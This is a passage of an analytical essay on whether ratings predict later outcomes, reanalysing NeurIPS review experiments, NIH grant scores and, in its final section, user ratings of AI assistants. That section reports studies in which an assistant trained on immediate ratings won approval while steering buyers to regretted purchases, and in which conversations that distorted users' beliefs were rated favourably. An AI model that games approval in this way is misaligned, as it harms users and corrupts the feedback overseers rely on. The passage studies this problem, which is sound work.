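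| Second ratings stay near the first ratings, and outcomes are lower | A stable gap explains the shortfall | Find out what users are rewarding, and select on later benefit |
| Second ratings fall part of the way, and outcomes are lower still | Noise and a stable gap both contribute | Report the two parts separately, and deal with both |
| The interval for the gap includes both zero and a gap that would matter | The data can't decide | Add more top answers, then more ratings of each |
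| Outcomes are higher than second ratings | Users underrate these answers, or the selecting rating and the outcome share an error | Select on an outsider's rating and repeat the test |
| Outcomes bend against first ratings but not against second ratings | Noise explains the bend | Look for careless or lenient raters, and for answers with few ratings |
| Outcomes also bend against second ratings | Approval and benefit diverge at the top, or the outcome scale has a ceiling | Check how many outcomes have the top mark |
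| There is no common scale, and outcomes form a straight line against second ratings | There is no sign of a bend, but the level remains untested | Check the corrected correlation, and repeat the rating question at follow-up |
| Original users repeat their high ratings, but new users don't | The cause is leniency, personal taste or flattery aimed at the user | Compare new users who share the original user's views with those who don't |
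| Second ratings are high in one pool and low in another | The verdict depends on whose approval matters | Define the relevant users and sample several pools of them |

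## Peer review, grants and AI assistants as test cases

To separate noise from a stable gap, researchers need two independent ratings of the same items and a later outcome for each item. Few real studies have all of these. Peer review in science comes closest, because reviewers score a paper before publication, other scientists cite it or ignore it for years afterwards, and some conferences have had two groups judge the same papers. (The normal-model figures below come from applying the earlier formulas to published numbers. The studies themselves don't report them.)

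### The 2014 NeurIPS experiment

NeurIPS is one of the main conferences in machine learning. In 2014 its programme chairs picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two committees that worked independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the experiment.

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
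|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 21 |
| First committee rejected | 22 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5% of them.

To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence split each of the conference's roughly 6,000 review scores into three parts:

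score = paper + reviewer's offset + reviewer's individual opinion of the paper.

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Cortes and Lawrence call the first part "objective quality", but it corresponds to stable approval, since it contains whatever reviewers agree on, right or wrong. They note that two committees that judged papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

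With the offsets removed, one review has a reliability of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50. Cortes and Lawrence compare this with the correlation between the two committees' scores, which was 0.55 with a standard error of 0.065, and conclude that the two figures agree. But the 0.50 is for a single review, while the committees' scores are averages, usually of three or more. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averages of three reviews should correlate at 0.75, which is three standard errors above the measured value. A correlation of 0.55 between averages of three reviews implies that a single review had a reliability of only about 0.29.

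The lower figure also fits the decisions better. Cortes and Lawrence used their variance estimates to simulate a conference with three reviewers per paper, and found that a second committee would accept about 62% of the first committee's choices. The real figure was about 50%. They attributed the difference to the small sample and the simplicity of the simulation, and their range of uncertainty includes 62%. A normal model with a correlation of 0.55 predicts 52%, which is close to the real figure without assuming bad luck.

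The correlation may be low because reviewers on the same committee shared errors. Most papers had only one committee, so the calculation would have attributed any error its members shared to the paper itself. To explain the low correlation, shared error would have to make up about a quarter of the 1.28. Discussion can produce such errors. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that discussion makes the members of a grant panel agree more with each other but less with other panels.

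A larger repeat of the experiment makes discussion a less likely explanation for the low reliability. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that NeurIPS had two committees review the same 882 papers in 2021. Their average scores correlated at 0.575 before the reviewers discussed the papers and at 0.586 afterwards. The committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, and again about half of the accepted papers would have changed in a rerun. So the low reliability seems to be a lasting feature of the conference, whatever its cause.

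Agreement was weakest at the very top. One committee recommended 29 papers for talks and other special presentations, the other recommended 25, and only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. Normal noise alone would produce much of this effect. With a correlation of 0.586, we would expect about seven papers on both lists, and three or fewer about 8% of the time. The committees also chose these papers partly for their interest to a broad audience, so the small overlap doesn't show that scores are noisier for the best papers than for the rest.

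### Do reviewers recognise only the weak papers?

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other papers had cited each submission. They used the logarithm of one plus the number of citations, because a few papers had very high counts. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between this measure and the average review score was 0.051 (standard error 0.049). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22 (standard error 0.038). They conclude that reviewers identified poor papers well but did badly at identifying good ones.

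Part of this contrast would appear even if reviewers judged good and bad papers equally well. The accepted papers are roughly the top quarter by score, so their scores are closer together than those of the rejected papers. The table shows the effect of this range restriction, assuming that scores are normally distributed, the committees accept every paper above a cut-off, and the relation between scores and citations is the same across all scores.

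| | All papers | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative spread of scores | 1 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Correlation in the model, set to match the rejected papers | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Measured correlation | Not comparable | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Range restriction lowers the correlation from 0.22 to about 0.15, which leaves a difference of 0.10 to explain. Sampling error in both correlations gives this difference a standard error of about 0.055, so it is 1.8 standard errors from zero. The data are consistent with reviewers judging strong papers just as well as weak ones, and also with scores carrying no information about citations among the accepted papers.

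The cut-off was less sharp than in the model, because area chairs and programme chairs settled the decisions on video calls and accepted some papers with lower scores than others they rejected. This makes the spread of scores in the two groups more similar than in the model. If the spreads were equal, range restriction would explain none of the contrast, and the difference would be 2.7 standard errors. Cortes and Lawrence published their scatter plots without scales, so readers can't check the actual spreads. But a low-scoring paper that got in probably had some other merit that won over the chairs. If that merit also attracted citations, it would weaken the correlation among accepted papers.

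Reviewers also scored whether a paper might have a major impact and how confident they were in their own review.

| Score | Correlation between committees | Correlation with citations, accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Potential impact | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 0.39 | 0.25 |

The quality score was the most consistent of the three and the worst at predicting citations. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clearly written papers make reviewers confident and also attract citations. That may well be right, but selection also makes the other two scores look better relative to quality. The committees chose papers mainly by quality, which narrowed the range of quality scores, probably much more than the range of confidence scores. In the model, the correlation between quality and citations over all submissions is 0.29, so the table doesn't show that confidence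 predicts citations better than quality does.

### How much of the weak correlation is noise?

Reviewer noise alone can't explain the weak correlations. If the part of the score that reviewers share completely determined citations, then with a reliability of 0.55, scores and citations would correlate at 0.74 over all papers, 0.63 among rejected papers and 0.48 among accepted ones. The measured correlations are far lower for both rejected and accepted papers.

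Correcting the model's correlation of 0.29 for noise in the reviews raises it to about 0.40. The rest of the shortfall could arise because reviewers agree on qualities that don't make a paper influential, or because citations measure influence with error. Citation error alone would explain it if merit accounted for only 16% of the variance in log citations. That figure is low but not absurd, since fashion, timing and the fame of the researchers also affect citations. Nobody has a second, independent measurement of each paper's influence, so we can't tell from the data how much each cause contributes.

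Several other problems affect the comparison:

- **Missing papers.** Cortes and Lawrence could not trace 584 of the 1,264 rejected papers. They searched for similar titles with the same contact author, so they missed papers that the researchers renamed or abandoned. If most of the missing papers had low scores and few citations, the true correlation among rejected papers is higher than 0.22.
- **Later publication.** A rejected paper with good scores had a better chance of getting into another respected conference, which would bring it citations. This could raise the 0.22 without any insight on the reviewers' part.
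- **The effect of acceptance.** A place at NeurIPS gives a paper earlier publication and more attention. Accepted papers also have higher scores, so pooling the two groups produces a strong correlation that partly reflects the conference's own influence.
- **Citations as benefit.** A paper can attract citations because it is fashionable or easy to criticise, while a useful method may spread through industry without any. Citations are therefore a doubtful stand-in for the good a paper does.

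Taking logarithms also changes the question, as it did with the team's very uneven outcomes. The most-cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. That rejection should matter a great deal to a conference that wants to maximise its total influence, but on the log scale the paper is only one of 680 points.

Srinivasan and Morgenstern (2021), in *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review*, read the same experiment more favourably. They say that reviewers' scores correlate moderately well with each other and with log citations, and that better incentives for reviewers might improve these correlations. "Moderately well" is a fair description of the agreement between committees. For citations, it fits accepted and rejected papers pooled together better than either group alone, and the pooled correlation includes the effect of acceptance on citations.

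The 2021 papers would allow a better test. NeurIPS accepted 2,334 that year, enough to reduce the standard error of the correlation among accepted papers to about 0.02. The 882 papers reviewed by two committees could also be used for the earlier plot of outcomes against second ratings, which would show whether citations level off among the best papers. That plot would still need to account for the effect of acceptance on citations.

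### The dispute over NIH grants

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks research proposals by percentile, and the best proposals get the lowest numbers. In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha analysed more than 130,000 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. According to a summary by Gigerenzer and colleagues, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents.

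Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that Li and Agha's data included many grants with scores too poor to win funding today. They reanalysed only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better. Scores explained 0.78% of the variance in productivity, a correlation of about 0.09. When they used the scores to predict which grants would get more citations than the median, the area under the curve was 0.54, where 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect. They suggested that reviewers might only identify the best fifth of proposals, with a lottery to choose among them.

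Narrowing the range was reasonable, because the NIH has to choose among proposals in that range, but it also lowers the correlation. If the underlying review scores are normally distributed and citations rise linearly with them, a correlation of 0.09 in the top fifth corresponds to about 0.19 over all proposals.

In the same data, each percentile point went with 9.6 fewer citations, so grants at the 5th percentile would average 96 more citations than grants at the 15th. That is a large difference when the median grant had about 128. The correlation is tiny because individual grants scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of about 600 citations. The scores are nearly useless for predicting how many citations one grant will get, but an agency that funds thousands can still gain from them. If it could fund half of this group, choosing by score instead of by lottery would bring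 about 48 more citations per grant, provided the line is straight and the scores are the reason for the difference.

Fang and colleagues also argue that scores predict nothing between the 3rd and 20th percentiles. Grants with scores of 2 or better had significantly more citations than all those with poorer scores, but grants with scores from 3 onwards did not. This test would often miss a steady decline in citations. There are roughly 5,000 grants at each percentile, so the difference between two neighbouring percentiles has a standard error of about 12 citations, which is larger than the expected difference of 9.6. Even if citations fell in a perfectly straight line, two neighbours would differ significantly only about one time in eight. A slope fitted to percentiles 3 to 20 alone would be a much better test.

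Gigerenzer and colleagues repeat the claim that there is essentially no signal between 2% and 20%, and cite the area of 0.54 as evidence. That figure covers all grants at the 20th percentile or better, including the top 2%, so it doesn't show where the signal stops. Gigerenzer and colleagues also suggest that reviewers may agree about the top 2% because those applicants are already famous. Fame could attract citations too, in which case even a strong correlation between ratings and citations would be little evidence of the proposals' quality.

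The slope may be too steep. Fang and colleagues note that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while funding became more competitive, so recent grants tend to have both better percentiles and more citations. However, Li and Agha had found that the year of funding didn't affect the result.

### Funded grants are not a random sample

*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) made the case for range restriction before Fang and colleagues' reanalysis. It covered 39,337 new NIH proposals from 2007 and 2008. The NIH funded 17.4% of them, and 97% of the funded ones were at the 30th percentile or better. Lindner and Nakamura worked at the NIH centre that runs most of this reviewing, so they had a stake in the argument, but their funding figures don't depend on it.

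A test for trainee pilots illustrates the effect. Scores correlated at 0.64 with success in training among all applicants, but at only 0.18 among the best-scoring 13%. The normal formula predicts a fall to 0.34, so range restriction explains most of the drop but perhaps not all of it. The training result was only pass or fail, so if nearly all of the best applicants passed, there was little difference left to predict.

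Two other features of NIH funding violate that formula's assumptions. About 15% of the funded proposals had worse scores than some that went unfunded. Between the 35th and 40th percentiles, the NIH funded about one proposal in 32, presumably those in which its staff saw something special. The results of these few grants are therefore weak evidence of how the unfunded proposals would have done, and they make the link between poor scores and poor results look weaker than it is.

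The NIH also negotiates changes after the review. Funded projects had smaller budgets and shorter durations than proposed, with larger cuts for those with worse scores. Staff and applicants may correct weaknesses that the reviewers found, but the score stays the same. A weak correlation between scores and outcomes could therefore mean that the reviewers were right and the applicants took their advice. A study of AI assistants would have the same problem if it asked users to rate one answer and then measured the benefit of an edited version.

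Lindner and Nakamura conclude that comparing funded grants' scores with their citations can't test peer review properly. A valid test would require funding projects at random across the whole range of scores. Agencies are unlikely to spend much on proposals their reviewers consider bad, but the lottery Fang and colleagues suggest would provide part of the data. Within the best-rated fifth of proposals, chance would decide which were funded, so staff preferences would no longer distort the comparison.

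Reviews are also noisy. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2025), in *Registered report protocol*, collect estimates of how reliable a single grant review is. Estimates ranged from 0.17 to 0.37 for the US National Science Foundation, more than 23,000 ratings for the Austrian Science Fund gave 0.26, and a Norwegian funder reached only 0.29 after trying to improve agreement. A single NeurIPS review, at about 0.29, is typical. At these levels, an agency would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per proposal to reach a reliability of 0.75.

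None of these reliabilities comes from the grants that Li and Agha or Fang and colleagues analysed. Neither dataset included a second panel's scores for the same proposals, so nobody can say how much of the weak relation in those data is reviewer noise. Even a reliability measured over all NIH proposals would overstate the reliability among the best fifth, where range restriction would reduce a value of 0.55 to about 0.29.

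### Users' ratings of AI assistants

Two studies compare people's immediate ratings of AI help with later outcomes. Neither had new people re-rate the top-rated conversations, so neither can show how much of any shortfall at the top noise would explain. They can still show whether noise explains the gaps they found.

In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, two assistants received nearly equal immediate ratings, but one led customers to worse purchases. The experiment had 200 participants and ten scenarios, with ten people using each assistant in each scenario. After choosing, each person rated the assistant twice, and buyers learned between the two ratings whether the product met their requirements. Of the buyers who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings, 64% regretted the purchase, compared with 23% of those who used the other assistant.

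Buyers' second ratings can't be used to estimate reliability, but people who bought nothing learned nothing new between ratings, so their pairs of ratings could give a rough estimate of occasion noise. The two ratings came so close together, though, that many people would have remembered their first. Because the assistant's replies were written in advance, the ratings from the ten people in each scenario could be used to estimate how much raters disagree.

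As explained earlier, noise is a poor explanation for the fall in the first assistant's ratings after buyers learned the outcome. Asking twice didn't lower the ratings by itself either, because the second assistant's average hardly moved. With only ten scenarios, a few unusual products could have produced the result, but the second assistant did better consistently across them.

The study also provides some evidence on whether customers who give higher ratings benefit more. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with the real value of the purchase for the assistant trained on hindsight, but not for the other. With about a hundred people per assistant, the reported p-values imply a correlation of roughly 0.34 for the first and between −0.07 and 0.07 for the second. The difference is two to three standard errors, depending on the sign of the second correlation. Range restriction can't explain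 the difference, since the two sets of ratings had a similar spread. Noise could explain it only if it were much greater for the second assistant, although people rated both in the same way.

The experiment shows a real gap, but in the average rather than at the top. Liang and colleagues also designed the experiment to make such a gap possible, because customers could learn about the products only from the assistant. It therefore doesn't show how often this happens when people can check what they read.

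In the training runs, a language model played the customers. One assistant trained on the customers' immediate ratings scored 0.97 on a satisfaction scale from −1 to 1, while the purchases were worth −0.71 on average. The standard errors are about 0.02 to 0.03, so chance can't explain the gap. But nearly all the assistant's ratings were five out of five, so nobody could use them to pick out the best conversations.

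In the other study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs or values or lead them to act against their own values. According to Anthropic, severe cases made up between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject.

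Sharma and colleagues then looked at conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and compared the share of thumbs-up in those with moderate or severe potential to the share overall. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the flagged conversations had a higher share than average, but a lower one when there were signs that users had acted on what the assistant told them. Users who had come to believe something false were an exception, and continued to rate the conversations favourably.

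Each conversation has only one rating, so the reliability of the ratings is unknown. Transient noise is still unlikely to explain the higher approval of flagged conversations. Sharma and colleagues selected these conversations by content, not by rating, so careless clicks should be equally common in both groups. Mistakes in flagging would mix ordinary conversations into the flagged group and make the difference look smaller. The difference could instead come from the kind of user or topic, although the pattern was similar across subjects.

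The later reversal is harder to interpret because it comes from comparing conversations that contain signs of action with others that don't, rather than early and late ratings of the same conversations. Users whose decision went badly may be more likely to come back and say so. If most of those who were happy with the result never mentioned it, approval would be lower in the conversations with signs of action even if most users had benefited.

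*Who's in Charge?* also acknowledges that there are no ratings of what Claude might have said instead, and that a thumbs-up covers a whole conversation rather than one answer. A user may approve of twenty helpful replies and not notice the one that did harm. Anthropic could learn more by asking a random sample of these users, some weeks later, how things had turned out, and by having other people rate the same conversations without seeing the users' ratings. Using private conversations would require the users' consent, and those who agreed might differ from those who didn't.
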